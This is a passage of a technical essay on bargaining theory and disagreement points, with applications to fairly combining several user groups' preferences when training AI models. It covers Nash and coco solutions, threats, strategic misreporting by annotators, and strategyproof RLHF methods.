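A very low fallback also makes the Nash solution behave much like maximising a weighted sum of utilities. If a party's fallback is −M, and M is much larger than the differences between the options, its implicit weight stays close to 1/M. If A and B both have a fallback of −10, A's share is 0.739, close to the 0.75 that maximises the plain sum. When everyone starts from the worst possible world, no party's gain is small, so the Nash solution gives nobody extra protection.

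The example was a reply to a supporter of Nash bargaining, who had first thought that defaults would not matter too much. The supporter then agreed that defaults were a problem, especially for large decisions involving many people, and expected that someone's interests or some desirable property of the rule would have to be sacrificed. The supporter most wanted to keep the extra weight for people whose preferences are least satisfied, and cared less about Nash's exact set-up, but acknowledged that without a disagreement point it may no longer be rational for everybody to take part. Another participant asked why a default was needed at all, when one could choose the option with the highest total utility. The answer was again that people have a reason to join a bargain that leaves nobody worse off than the default.

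### Each party's worst case and separate AI systems

Game theorists often set the disagreement point at each party's maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. These payoffs need not all come from the same outcome, because each party has its own worst case. Some agreement nearly always improves on them, except in a purely competitive situation, where whatever one party gains another loses.

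Using each person's worst case as the disagreement point favours people who are hard to hurt, because a person's worst case involves everyone else doing their best to make that person's life terrible. Suppose two people can divide ten units of utility in any way they like. One can manage alone and has a worst case of 0, while the other depends on medical care and has a worst case of −6. The Nash solution gives each a gain of 8 over their worst case, so the first ends up with 8 units and the second with 2. The result is the same as if they had threatened each other, although neither did. Bargaining theorists have also studied fallbacks that the parties choose as threats.

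A less hostile alternative is for each party to have its own AI system that pursues only that party's aims. Treutlein considers a similar fallback for agents with different values, an equilibrium in which each does what is best by its own values and ignores the others' values. This disagreement point favours parties with the resources to build a good system. Sometimes no agreement improves on it. Two groups that want different writing styles, for example, will both be fully satisfied with separate models if they can afford them. They have a reason to share a model only if separate ones would cost more, perform worse or interfere with each other.

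It also matters whether the separate systems already exist. A system that A already runs provides income during an impasse, while one that A could build only by leaving the talks is just an outside option.

With more than two parties, some of them could also build a system together and leave the rest out. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution may then be unstable, because a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating among themselves. Their cooperation can also leave an outsider worse off than if nobody had cooperated, so the outsider would accept less than their fallback payoff to keep the subgroup from forming.

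Sometimes no agreement can give everyone at least what they would get with separate systems and also leave no subgroup with a reason to break away. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the equilibrium with separate systems as the disagreement point, and suggests a different point that guarantees a stable agreement. The guarantee relies on the assumption that each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions from the others' actions.

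### A world without people

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has considered using everyone's death as the disagreement point. A practical reason for this choice is that if people fail to agree on a safe AI system, somebody may build an unsafe one that kills everyone. This disagreement point also treats people more equally than using each person's worst case would, and it guarantees everyone an outcome they consider no worse than death.

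But the guarantee also covers people who would prefer an empty world. If even one person among eight billion prefers a world without people to every alternative, that person will accept no outcome in which anybody survives, and the bargain ends with the empty world. The status quo has the same weakness as a disagreement point, since one person who prefers it to every alternative can block any change.

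The developer could exclude such people, but would need a rule for deciding whom to exclude. In a discussion of Kosoy's idea, a critic pointed out that excluding anyone too willing to let the bargain fail might also exclude altruists who fear the future will contain enormous suffering. Kosoy was prepared to discount the views of people who would actually choose extinction to prevent suffering, and thought there were few of them.

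The result may be harsh even if nobody prefers extinction. If millions of people want to see some notorious person suffer, the Nash solution may leave that person only slightly better off than dead, because one person's gain is a single factor in a product of millions. Kosoy thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would do better, since it measures each person's gain as a fraction of their largest possible gain and raises the smallest fraction. Its result could still be poor if people's largest possible gains differ enormously.

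Kosoy has also suggested bargaining twice. In the first bargain, the disagreement point is everyone's death, and the AI system evaluates each person's preferences as if everyone else's experiences were what that person wanted them to be. Someone who wants others to suffer therefore counts as satisfied on that point, and can't use the wish to block an agreement. The outcome becomes the disagreement point for a second bargain, which uses people's actual preferences. People can then bargain to change things they dislike in each other's lives, but from a starting point that hostile preferences did not determine.

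The critic raised the case of someone who wants to experience another person's suffering in full detail. The first bargain would not remove that wish, because it concerns the wisher's own experience. Kosoy hoped that a more careful definition of one's own experience would solve the problem, but did not have one.

### Kosoy's recursive fallback

Kosoy has made another proposal, which derives the fallback from smaller bargains:

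1. If there is only one person, choose the outcome that this person likes best.
2. For a larger group, remove one person at a time, and find the solution for the others in a world where the removed person does not exist.
3. Set each person's fallback to the lowest utility they get in any of these solutions.
4. Apply the Nash solution to the whole group with these fallbacks.

A person's utility is usually, but not always, lowest in the world without them. Using each person's lowest utility as their fallback ensures that some feasible outcome is better than the fallback for everybody.

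Suppose a selfish person gets a utility of 1 from existing and 0 otherwise, and a second person, who wants nobody to exist, gets a utility of minus the number of people alive. If the selfish person chose alone, they would choose to live, which gives the second person a utility of −1. If the second person chose alone, they would choose an empty world, which gives the selfish person 0. These two utilities are the fallbacks. If the selfish person survives with probability p, the utilities are p and −p, so the gains over the fallbacks are p and 1 − p. The product of these gains is largest at p = 1/2.

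With n selfish people, each has a fallback of 0. The person who wants nobody to exist has a fallback of −n, because without that person everyone else would live. If each selfish person survives with probability p, the product of gains is

pⁿ × n(1 − p),

which is largest at p = n/(n + 1). Nine selfish people would each have a 90% chance of survival, and a million would each have a 99.9999% chance. The expected number of selfish people who don't survive is also n/(n + 1), so it stays just under one, however large the population is.

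If two people each value how many of the two survive, instead of only their own survival, the expected number of survivors rises from 1.33 to 1.5. Caring about each other strengthens their joint position because each now has a fallback of 0.5, the expected number of survivors when one of them faces the hostile person alone.

Kosoy sees resistance to outliers as the main attraction of this method. It works well against a single hostile person, but much less well against a group of them. With m people who want nobody to exist, the same procedure gives each selfish person a survival probability of

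n/(n + 1) × n/(n + 2) × … × n/(n + m).

With 100 selfish people and 10 hostile ones, the survival probability is 59%. With 1,000 and 100, it is less than 1%, although the proportions are the same. Each hostile person's fallback is a world in which the other hostile people have already won their concessions, so each additional hostile person demands a further concession. If their fallback were a world in which all the selfish people live, the ordinary Nash solution would give a survival probability of n/(n + m), which is 91% in both cases.

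In the discussion that followed, one participant preferred each person's worst case as the fallback, because nobody would then end up worse off than they could guarantee for themselves. A low starting point might also make people more willing to accept a wide range of improvements. Kosoy replied that few people could survive alone, and that not existing might be far better than a life in which everyone else is trying to cause harm.

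The same participant was uneasy about a method that compares outcomes with worlds from which real people have disappeared. Kosoy answered that the method only considers such worlds, and chooses one only if enough people want it strongly enough. Kosoy agreed, though, that it might be better to give less weight to preferences about how other people live. Kosoy also described a version in which nobody has to disappear. It finds the best outcome for everyone except one person, who still exists but whose preferences do not count. But in this version, a person the others hate may have a fallback worse than death.

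## Threats and false reports of preference

A party can improve its result, without adding anything to what the parties could achieve together, by threatening to make its opponent's fallback worse or by lying about its own preferences. Suppose A could lower B's fallback from 0 to −1 without lowering its own. The Nash solution would then maximise x(√(1−x) + 1), and A's share of the effort would rise from 2/3 to 8/9 without A having to carry out the threat.

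### Nash's game of threats

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's theory to bargains in which the parties choose their fallbacks. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes this game in two stages. First, each player declares a threat, the strategy it will use if negotiations break down. The two threats determine the disagreement point. The players then agree on an efficient outcome and share the gains over that point.

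Harsanyi explains in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) that the players can make irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements. The threats have to be irrevocable because a player whose threat has failed would often rather not carry it out. Treutlein notes that Nash proved the resulting disagreement point exists and is unique when there are two players.

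The theory is simplest when players can pay each other and value money linearly. Let s be the largest total payoff they can reach together, and let t₁ and t₂ be their payoffs if both carry out their threats. They split the surplus equally, so player 1 gets

t₁ + (s − t₁ − t₂)/2 = s/2 + (t₁ − t₂)/2.

The threats do not affect s, the largest total payoff the players can reach together. Let t₁ and t₂ be the players' payoffs if they carry out their threats. Player 1 wants to make t₁ − t₂ as large as possible and player 2 wants to make it as small as possible, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game. If the value of this game is v, player 1 gets s/2 + v/2 and player 2 gets s/2 − v/2. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call this division the cooperative–competitive value, or coco value. With side payments, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions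 all give this division when the players choose their own threats.

In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 40 customers a day and a beach with 100. Vendor 1 earns $1 per hot dog and vendor 2 earns $2. If they choose the same place, they share its customers.

| | Vendor 2 at airport | Vendor 2 at beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at airport | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at beach | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

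The vendors earn the most together, 240, when vendor 1 goes to the airport and vendor 2 goes to the beach. If each instead tries to maximize its own earnings minus the other's, both go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns 50 less than vendor 2. The coco value splits the 240 equally, then shifts half of that difference from vendor 1 to vendor 2, which gives vendor 1 120 − 25 = 95 and vendor 2 145. Vendor 1 earns only 40 at the airport, so vendor 2 pays it 55.

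This result seems reasonable because both vendors would go to the beach without a deal. But the same formula rewards extortion, for example when party 1 can do $1,000 of damage to party 2 at no cost to itself.

| Party 1's choice | Party 1's payoff | Party 2's payoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave party 2 alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do the damage | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

The best total is 0 and the value of the difference game is 1,000, so party 2 has to pay party 1 $500. The formula treats the $1,000 that the parties save by avoiding the damage as a gain from trade and divides it equally. If doing the damage cost party 1 $400, the threat would be worth half of $600, or $300, and if it cost party 1 as much as it cost party 2, the threat would be worth nothing.

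That last result changes with more players. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the value to any number of players by averaging over the ways they could split into two opposing teams. In one example, a single player chooses whether everyone, including itself, gets a payoff of 1 or 0. Against one other player, this power gains the player nothing. Against three others, the player gets 1.5 and the others get about 0.83 each. In a very large group, the player gets about a quarter of the total payoff.

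Kohlberg and Neyman compare this player to a regulator who can withhold approval for no valid reason. If the expected punishment for doing so is a fraction c of the lost output, the value of the regulator's position is multiplied by (1 − c)², so an expected punishment of half the lost output removes three quarters of the value. Competition between regulators also reduces this value. Two regulators' positions are worth 42% of the output if both must approve, but only 8.5% if approval from either is enough.

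### Which axiom must go

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects that a society that used the coco value would encourage everyone to invent worse ways of hurting each other. The coco value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms, so avoiding this result requires rejecting at least one of them. Diffractor rejects monotonicity in actions, which requires that a player never lose by gaining an option.

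The example of the $1,000 threat shows how this axiom helps the threatener. Suppose party 1 must do the damage unless party 2 pays it $500. Party 2 would pay. If party 1 is then given the option of leaving party 2 alone, the axiom implies that party 1 can't end up worse off, so it must still get $500.

Diffractor accepts that party 2 should pay someone who cannot avoid causing harm, but not someone who could simply stop. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, also suggests that an extra option can be a disadvantage. Any sensible opponent will swerve if a driver's car never had a steering wheel, but can demand that a driver with a wheel sometimes swerve too.

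Without the axiom, a party might gain by hiding or destroying its options, as a driver in a game of chicken would by throwing away the steering wheel. The shorter paper *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) defends the axiom on the ground that an arbitrator should not punish players for revealing more options.

### Fallbacks that a party would really choose

Diffractor proposes ignoring threats that a party makes only because it expects the other to give in. Each party's fallback must be its best response to the other's fallback, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. Diffractor prefers a more general concept, correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal assigns each party an action and neither gains by deviating. Computers can find correlated equilibria efficiently, and mixing two of them gives another. The parties then split the surplus over this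 fallback equally.

If causing the $1,000 of damage costs party 1 even one dollar, its only best response is to leave party 2 alone. The threat is worth nothing, although the coco value would still give party 1 $499.50 when the cost is one dollar. If the damage costs party 1 nothing, it is indifferent, and causing the damage is also a best response. Party 1 could then receive anything from $0 to $500, depending on which fallback the parties use.

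This is a case of the first problem that Diffractor leaves open, which is how to choose among many possible equilibria. The second is how to extend the method to more than two parties. The division would then depend on what each coalition could achieve by itself, which in turn depends on whether everyone else unites against it or acts separately.

A commenter raised an objection from decision theory. Under updateless and functional decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that does best overall and follows it even when another action would be better at the time. Such an agent could decide to drive straight in Chicken whenever bargaining fails, because an opponent who foresees this will give way. It would carry out its threat, so Diffractor could not dismiss it as a bluff. The commenter added that agents could change their preferences before bargaining to get a more favourable equilibrium,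 but didn't consider this a strong argument, since the method doesn't encourage honest reporting anyway.

The first argument also applies to the victim, who can adopt a policy of never giving in. If the threatener foresees this, it has nothing to gain from the threat. If each side commits without knowing about the other's commitment, the threatener may carry out the threat.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AI agents that can make credible commitments before they bargain and may not reach an equilibrium. One agent might commit to demanding everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept, and otherwise to fighting for at least half. The other might refuse to receive information about such commitments, to give its opponent less reason to make them. If one agent commits to demanding 50% and the other 70%, the bargain fails, and each carries out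 the policy it announced for that case, which may be to start a conflict.

### Protected boundaries

Critch has suggested a different way to choose the fallback, starting from the protections that exist before a negotiation begins. After a failed business deal, people can usually go home and carry on with their lives. Norms against attacking others or interfering in their homes keep this fallback roughly the same whatever happens in the talks. Critch argues that a fixed disagreement point makes little sense without such protection, because each side can change what the other will get if the talks fail.

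If party 2's property is protected in this way, its fallback is 0 and the $1,000 threat is worth nothing. This remains true even if doing the damage costs party 1 nothing, or if party 1 has committed to doing it, so Critch's proposal avoids two difficulties with Diffractor's. But the parties need to agree on where the boundaries are, which is often what states at war are fighting about, and somebody has to enforce them. It is also unclear whether Kohlberg and Neyman's regulator crosses a boundary by refusing to sign something.

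A developer who computes a bargain between groups of users can easily keep threats from affecting it by not counting any harm that one group threatens to do to another. It is harder to tell whether the groups are reporting their preferences honestly.

### Pretending to be less averse to risk

Suppose B claims that its utility is 1 − x when it is really √(1−x). The Nash solution then splits the effort evenly. B's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and its true utility from 0.577 to 0.707, while A's utility falls from 0.667 to 0.5.

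This lie works because the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give a player less if it is more risk-averse, as the economists Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved for agreements that involve no risk. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, finds a similar disadvantage in a model that does not use Nash's axioms. Two players choose how tough to be, and toughness increases the risk that the talks break down. The more risk-averse player gets a smaller share. But when a developer computes the bargain, no talks can break down, so B receives less effort for being cautious only because of the rule the developer chose.

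In 1979, Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed how far such a lie should go. When two people divide a single good under the Nash solution, each does best to report a linear utility, whatever the other reports, as long as neither can claim to like risk. The rule gives more to a party whose reported utility rises by a larger percentage with each extra bit of the good. For a utility that starts at zero and never gets steeper, this percentage is highest when the utility is a straight line. If both parties report linear utilities, they get equal shares whatever their real preferences are.

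If B goes further and reports (1−x)², as if it enjoyed risk, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for the whole unit. B's true expected utility is then 0.5, less than it gets by being honest.

Other rules reward different lies.

| Rule | B's share if honest | B's lie | B's share after lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.333 | Reports 1 − x | 0.500 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.382 | Reports 1 − x | 0.500 |
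| Egalitarian | 0.382 | Halves its utility | 0.610 |
| Utilitarian sum | 0.250 | Doubles its utility | 1.000 |

Because the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are scale invariant, a party gains nothing by scaling up all its reported utilities, but it can still gain by lying about its fallback. For example, B could raise its share under the Nash solution to 0.527 by falsely claiming a fallback of 0.4.

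When the parties divide a single unit, B's lie about risk gives B part of A's share but wastes none of the unit. Lies can do more harm when a good compromise exists. Suppose two groups of users each have a favourite answer, worth 1 to them and 0 to the other group, and a third answer is worth 0.9 to both. If they disagree, both get 0. With honest reports, the Nash solution always gives the third answer. If group 1 claims the third answer is worth only 0.2 to it, the model gives group 1's favourite 3/8 of the time and the compromise 5/8 of the time.

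| Who lies about the compromise | Group 1's true utility | Group 2's true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only group 1 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Group 1 gains 0.04 by lying, and group 2 loses 0.34. If both groups tell the same lie, the compromise seems worse than alternating between their favourites, so the model never gives it. Each group would like to be the only liar, as each driver in the game of Chicken would like to be the only one who doesn't swerve.

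### Annotators who exaggerate

Although annotators do not report a utility function directly, they can exaggerate their preferences by choosing more consistently, since consistent raters appear to have stronger preferences. If the simulated raters who like concise answers had picked them 99% of the time instead of 85%, the fitted reward gap would have risen from 1.73 to 4.60.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) says that methods that adjust the weight of each worker's feedback largely assume that the workers are honest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that ordinary RLHF can also reward lies, because it ranks answers by their Borda score. An annotator can help a favourite answer by claiming that its closest rival is worse than answers the annotator actually likes less. One person has little influence in a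 large pool, but an organised group has more to gain from lying under bargaining, because each group has its own factor in the Nash product.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators who misreport their preferences to influence the final policy. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by doing this. They show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. The first maximises total utility, and the second maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator. With the first method, a single dishonest annotator can remove almost all of the possible benefit. In their example, this annotator disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

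They also prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method (one that gives annotators no reason to lie) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case, however much data is collected. For ten annotators, that is 10%. The proof treats training as an election and uses Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either obey one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. The first kind of rule does badly when everybody else wants the opposite of what that voter wants, and the second does badly when both options are nearly worthless.

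*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes strategyproof rules for cases where each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Such a rule in effect offers each participant a menu of possible model behaviours. The other participants' reports determine what is on that menu, so nobody can add options to their own menu by lying. The rule must then choose a behaviour that is every participant's favourite from their own menu.

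Two simple rules meet this condition. One holds a separate vote on each choice between two answers and counts only which answer people prefer, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. But a small majority with a mild preference can then overrule a large minority with a strong one. The other rule, random dictatorship, picks a participant at random and follows that person's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can give everyone the same expected utility as this lottery.

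Random dictatorship never chooses a compromise. In the two-group example, it gives each group an expected utility of 0.5, the same as the Nash solution gives when both groups lie. If only one group lies, both groups do better under the Nash solution. A developer may therefore be better off accepting some dishonesty than insisting on a rule that prevents it completely.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that nearly removes the incentive to lie. It estimates how much weight each annotator gives to each feature of an answer, then takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five people give formality weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If the last person claims a weight of 1,000, the average rises from 4 to 202, but the median is still 3. The method also allows for uncertainty in these estimates by choosing the policy with the best worst-case result. Others have proposed paying annotators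 for honest answers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think this is often impractical.

The method avoids the 1/k limit by assuming that a model can combine any level of one feature with any level of another. Real features conflict. For example, an answer can't be both very short and very detailed. The method also needs a large group whose median preference is close to its average. If 60 people slightly dislike a feature and 40 strongly want it, the median is a slight dislike.

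Even then, small errors in the estimates leave some incentive to lie. The bound on what an annotator can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. One term in the bound on the loss in average utility also grows with the number of annotators. To keep that term constant while going from ten annotators to a hundred, a developer would need about a hundred times as many comparisons from each annotator.

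## Training one model on the bargained rewards of several groups

If annotators answer honestly, or if a developer accepts some exaggeration, their comparisons can provide the utilities for a bargain between groups. With the Nash solution, the procedure has five steps:

1. Record which group each comparison comes from.
2. Fit a separate reward R_m to the comparisons of each group m.
3. Choose a fallback policy π₀ and estimate its average reward for each group, V_m(π₀).
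4. Choose an exponent p_m for each group, such as its share of the users.
5. Find the policy π that maximises the sum over all groups of p_m × log(V_m(π) − V_m(π₀)).

The last step can use ordinary RLHF with the Nash solution's implicit weights. The developer trains for a short time on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, where each group's weight is its exponent divided by its gain so far, then measures the gains on a sample of prompts, updates the weights and repeats. (Nash-MTL, a method for training on several tasks, instead bargains over each update of the model's parameters.)

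Training has to start from a policy that already gives every group some gain, because a group with zero gain would have infinite weight. The rounds also have to be short. When two groups want opposite answers, a slight imbalance in the weights makes one answer earn a higher reward, and after a long round the model would give that answer every time.

RLHF also penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) subtracts this penalty from each group's average reward. The unit of reward then matters again, since doubling one group's rewards without doubling the penalty changes the result. A developer can avoid this by capping the distance from the reference policy instead of penalising it. The cap only removes some policies from the feasible set, so the Nash solution remains scale invariant.

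### Opposite answers to one prompt

Suppose 60% of users want one answer to a prompt and 40% want the opposite answer. Each group values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. If the groups don't reach an agreement, the model refuses to answer, which both groups also value at 0.

| Rule | Chance of the majority's answer | Majority's average reward | Minority's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
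| Weighted average | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted Nash | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Worst-off group | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If p is the probability that the model gives the majority's answer, the weighted average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is largest when p is 1. The weighted Nash solution maximises p^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4, which is largest when p is 0.6. The worst-off rule maximises the lower of the two groups' average rewards and ignores the sizes of the groups.

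A stability condition called the ex-ante core, used in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025), supports the 60/40 split. A policy meets this condition if no coalition could do better using only a share of the probability equal to its share of the people. The minority could use its 40% to get an average reward of 0.4, so it would object to the weighted average. The majority could get 0.6, so it would object to an even split. Only the 60/40 split gives neither group a reason to object.

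### The zero of the reward scale

Comparisons do not fix the zero point of a fitted reward, so they do not determine which policy has the largest product of raw rewards. If the developer adds a constant C to both groups' rewards in the example, that policy gives the majority's answer with probability 0.6 + 0.2C, which is 80% when C is 1 and 100% when C is 2.

Zhong and colleagues add such a constant to make every group's average reward positive. They note that different constants may lead to different policies, and their guarantees hold only for the constant the developer has fixed. Xiong and Singh assume that every reward has the same known average under some base policy, which also sets a zero and therefore an implicit fallback. Garrido-Merchán observes that designers have to specify a fallback but usually leave it implicit.

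In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider rules that score each answer using only the groups' rewards for that answer. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum ranks answers the same way wherever the zero of each group's reward is set. They conclude that this excludes the Nash product and the worst-off rule.

Measuring gains from a fallback policy avoids the problem. If a group's rewards all rise by c, the values of the trained policy and the fallback both rise by c, so the gain V_m(π) − V_m(π₀) doesn't change. This holds even if c differs from prompt to prompt, since both policies answer the same prompts. The Nash solution is also scale invariant, so with gains measured this way, the comparisons don't need to fix either a zero or a unit for the rewards.

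The reference policy is a convenient fallback because the developer already has it and can sample its answers. A refusal could also be the fallback, but the developer would need comparisons between refusals and other answers to estimate how much each group values a refusal.

### Gains from trade between prompts

The reference policy has the same weakness as any status quo. In the 60/40 example, if it gives each answer half the time, any change hurts one group, so the model has to stay as it is. The same would happen if the reference policy gave the minority's answer 90% of the time, so an accident of the model's earlier training would determine the result.

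The groups can escape this deadlock if they care about different prompts. Suppose they also disagree about a second prompt, and the two prompts are equally common. The table shows how much each group values its own favourite answer to each prompt, with the other group's favourite worth 0 to it.

| | Majority's reward gap | Minority's reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 3 | 1 |
| Second prompt | 1 | 3 |

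If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, both groups get an average reward of 1. A policy that always gives the majority's favourite on the first prompt and the minority's favourite on the second raises both averages to 1.5. This policy is the Nash solution whenever the majority's exponent is between 1/4 and 3/4. Zhong and colleagues make such trades possible by averaging each group's reward over all prompts before multiplying across groups.

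The weighted average picks the same two answers with these units, but it would pick the majority's preferred answer on both prompts if the majority's gaps were 9 and 3.

The trade relies on comparing reward gaps within each group. A gap of 3 means raters choose their favourite 95% of the time, and a gap of 1 means they do so 73% of the time. If the minority chose more consistently on the second prompt only because the answers were easier to tell apart, the developer would overestimate how much the minority gains there.

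The bargaining solution also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose users send the first prompt nine times as often as the second. Always giving the majority's answer to that prompt would now leave the minority with an average reward of 0.3, compared with 0.6 under the reference policy. The weighted Nash solution gives the majority's answer to the first prompt only about 61% of the time, and still gives the minority's answer to the second prompt every time. A developer who collects prompts from one kind of user therefore changes the solution, even if the reward estimates are perfect.

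### Estimating a reward for every group

Fitting a separate reward for each group leaves less data for each one. Zhong and colleagues (2024) address this by assuming that the groups' rewards differ but depend on a small number of shared features. They use the comparisons from all groups to identify these features, and each group's own comparisons to estimate how much it values them.

They then allow for errors in the estimates. For each candidate policy, they calculate the Nash product under the least favourable rewards still plausible given the data, and choose the policy with the highest result. This makes the chosen policy less likely to rely on answers that only seem good because few raters compared them. The bound on the loss from limited data has the same form for the Nash product, the average and the worst-off rule, so the amount of data needed gives little reason to prefer one over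 the others.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with three prompts, nine possible answers to each, and 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences. As the number of comparisons for the parties with the least data rose from 150 to 3,000, the method consistently came closer to the best Nash product than fitting each party separately or pooling all the comparisons. Separate fitting improved with more data, but pooling stayed far from the best product because one reward could not represent three clusters. The simulation did not use a language model, and the method chose only among policies that always give the same answer to a prompt.

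Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found a similar problem in language tasks. They tested MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a reward for each group and trains the model to maximise the lowest average reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In one experiment on film reviews, a majority of simulated annotators preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. With less data, its reward was estimated too poorly for maximising the lowest reward to help it much.

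Mukherjee and colleagues also let the groups share features, which raised the win rate by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF in tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue. But their rule still compares the groups' raw rewards, so it depends on each reward's zero point and unit, which preference comparisons don't determine.

The Nash solution is also sensitive to errors in estimating the gains of small groups. If a group's true gain is 0.10 and the developer estimates it at 0.05, the group gets twice the weight it should in the next round of training. An estimate of zero would stop the calculation, even though the group has gained something.

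### What each group could do alone

Instead of using the reference policy, a developer could base the fallback on what each group would achieve without the others. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) does this for systems that learn by trial and error, such as adaptive clinical trials. In these trials, some patients are worse off because they receive an inferior treatment, and later patients benefit from the knowledge that it is inferior.

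Suppose groups A and B can both receive an old treatment, and each also has access to a better one of its own. To learn that the old treatment is worse, A would need 100 trials by itself and B would need 60. If they share their results, 100 trials are enough for both. Each trial lowers a patient's health by one unit in A and three units in B, so the plan that does the least total harm is for A to do all 100. A then gains nothing from sharing, while B avoids all its trials.

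Under the Nash solution, A does 70 trials and B does 30, so each group avoids 30 trials. The total cost is 160 units, compared with a minimum of 100 and with 280 if the groups learn separately. Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, policies that minimise the total cost leave some group with no gain. They also show that, with G groups, the Nash solution keeps at least a fraction of the largest possible saving that is proportional to 1/√G.

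The method was applied to data on warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. The Nash solution balanced the gains across racial and age groups better than the policy that minimised total cost, and its total cost was only slightly higher.

For a language model, the corresponding fallback is for each group to train a model on its own comparisons. Like other fallbacks based on separate AI systems, it favours groups with more resources. This one also favours those with more comparisons. Countries that train a shared model without pooling their data can differ greatly in both.

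A fallback can also be a simple baseline, as in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, which uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for fair prediction. In one example, a model predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their ages, and the fallback is to predict the average income for everyone. Compared with that fallback, the best model for non-white workers could reduce their prediction error about ten times as much as the best model for white workers could reduce theirs.

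A common method for group fairness minimises the largest regret, meaning the gap between a group's error and the error of its own best model. In this example, it achieves 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but makes predictions for white workers worse than the baseline, by 74% of their possible improvement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both groups 57% of their possible improvement. These were small prediction models, for which each group's best result is easy to find. The developer of a language model would have to train a separate model for each group to estimate that result.

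### Bargaining without numerical rewards

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, try to avoid numerical rewards by measuring how highly each party ranks a policy among all possible policies. If a party prefers a policy to 70% of the alternatives, the policy's rank is 0.7, whatever the units of the party's reward. The space of policies is continuous, so they calculate this percentage as a share of its volume. Their experiments favoured quantile fairness, which aims for a policy that every party ranks highly.

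These ranks depend on how the developer lists the possible answers. With two opposite answers, a policy that gives each answer half the time ranks at 0.5 for both groups. If the developer adds a reworded copy of the majority's answer, more of the possible policies suit the majority, and the old policy's rank for the majority falls to 0.25. To equalise the ranks, the model now has to give the majority's answer, in either wording, 71% of the time. This is a serious problem for language models, which can word the same answer in countless ways. Adding the copy does not change the Nash solution.

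In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) worry about distortions, including some from RLHF, that stretch some parts of the utility scale more than others. Scale invariance does not protect against these distortions. Suppose two parties bargain over a setting between 0 and 1. One wants 0, the other wants 1, and each loses the square of the distance from its favourite. If each party loses 1 when they fail to agree, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both 0.5. If the first party's loss is instead the fourth power of the distance, its ranking of the settings stays the same, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62.

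Gupta and colleagues prove that no method can always find either solution using only the direction in which each party would like to move. Their method, DiBS, uses these directions and each party's favourite point. At every step it adds up the directions, giving more weight to parties further from their favourites. In the example it settles at 0.5 with either loss. The mediator can estimate the directions by asking the parties whether they prefer a proposed change to the current outcome.

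DiBS compares distances instead of utilities. This is reasonable for the problems on which Gupta and colleagues tested it, arranging agents in a formation and choosing a stock portfolio. For language models, it is unclear what distance would mean. Two models with very different parameters can behave alike, and a small change in parameters can matter greatly to one group. The steps also don't use the disagreement point, so a party can end up below its fallback. If the fourth-power loss reflects a party's real attitude to risk, a bargaining solution arguably should depend on it.

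### Comparisons without group labels

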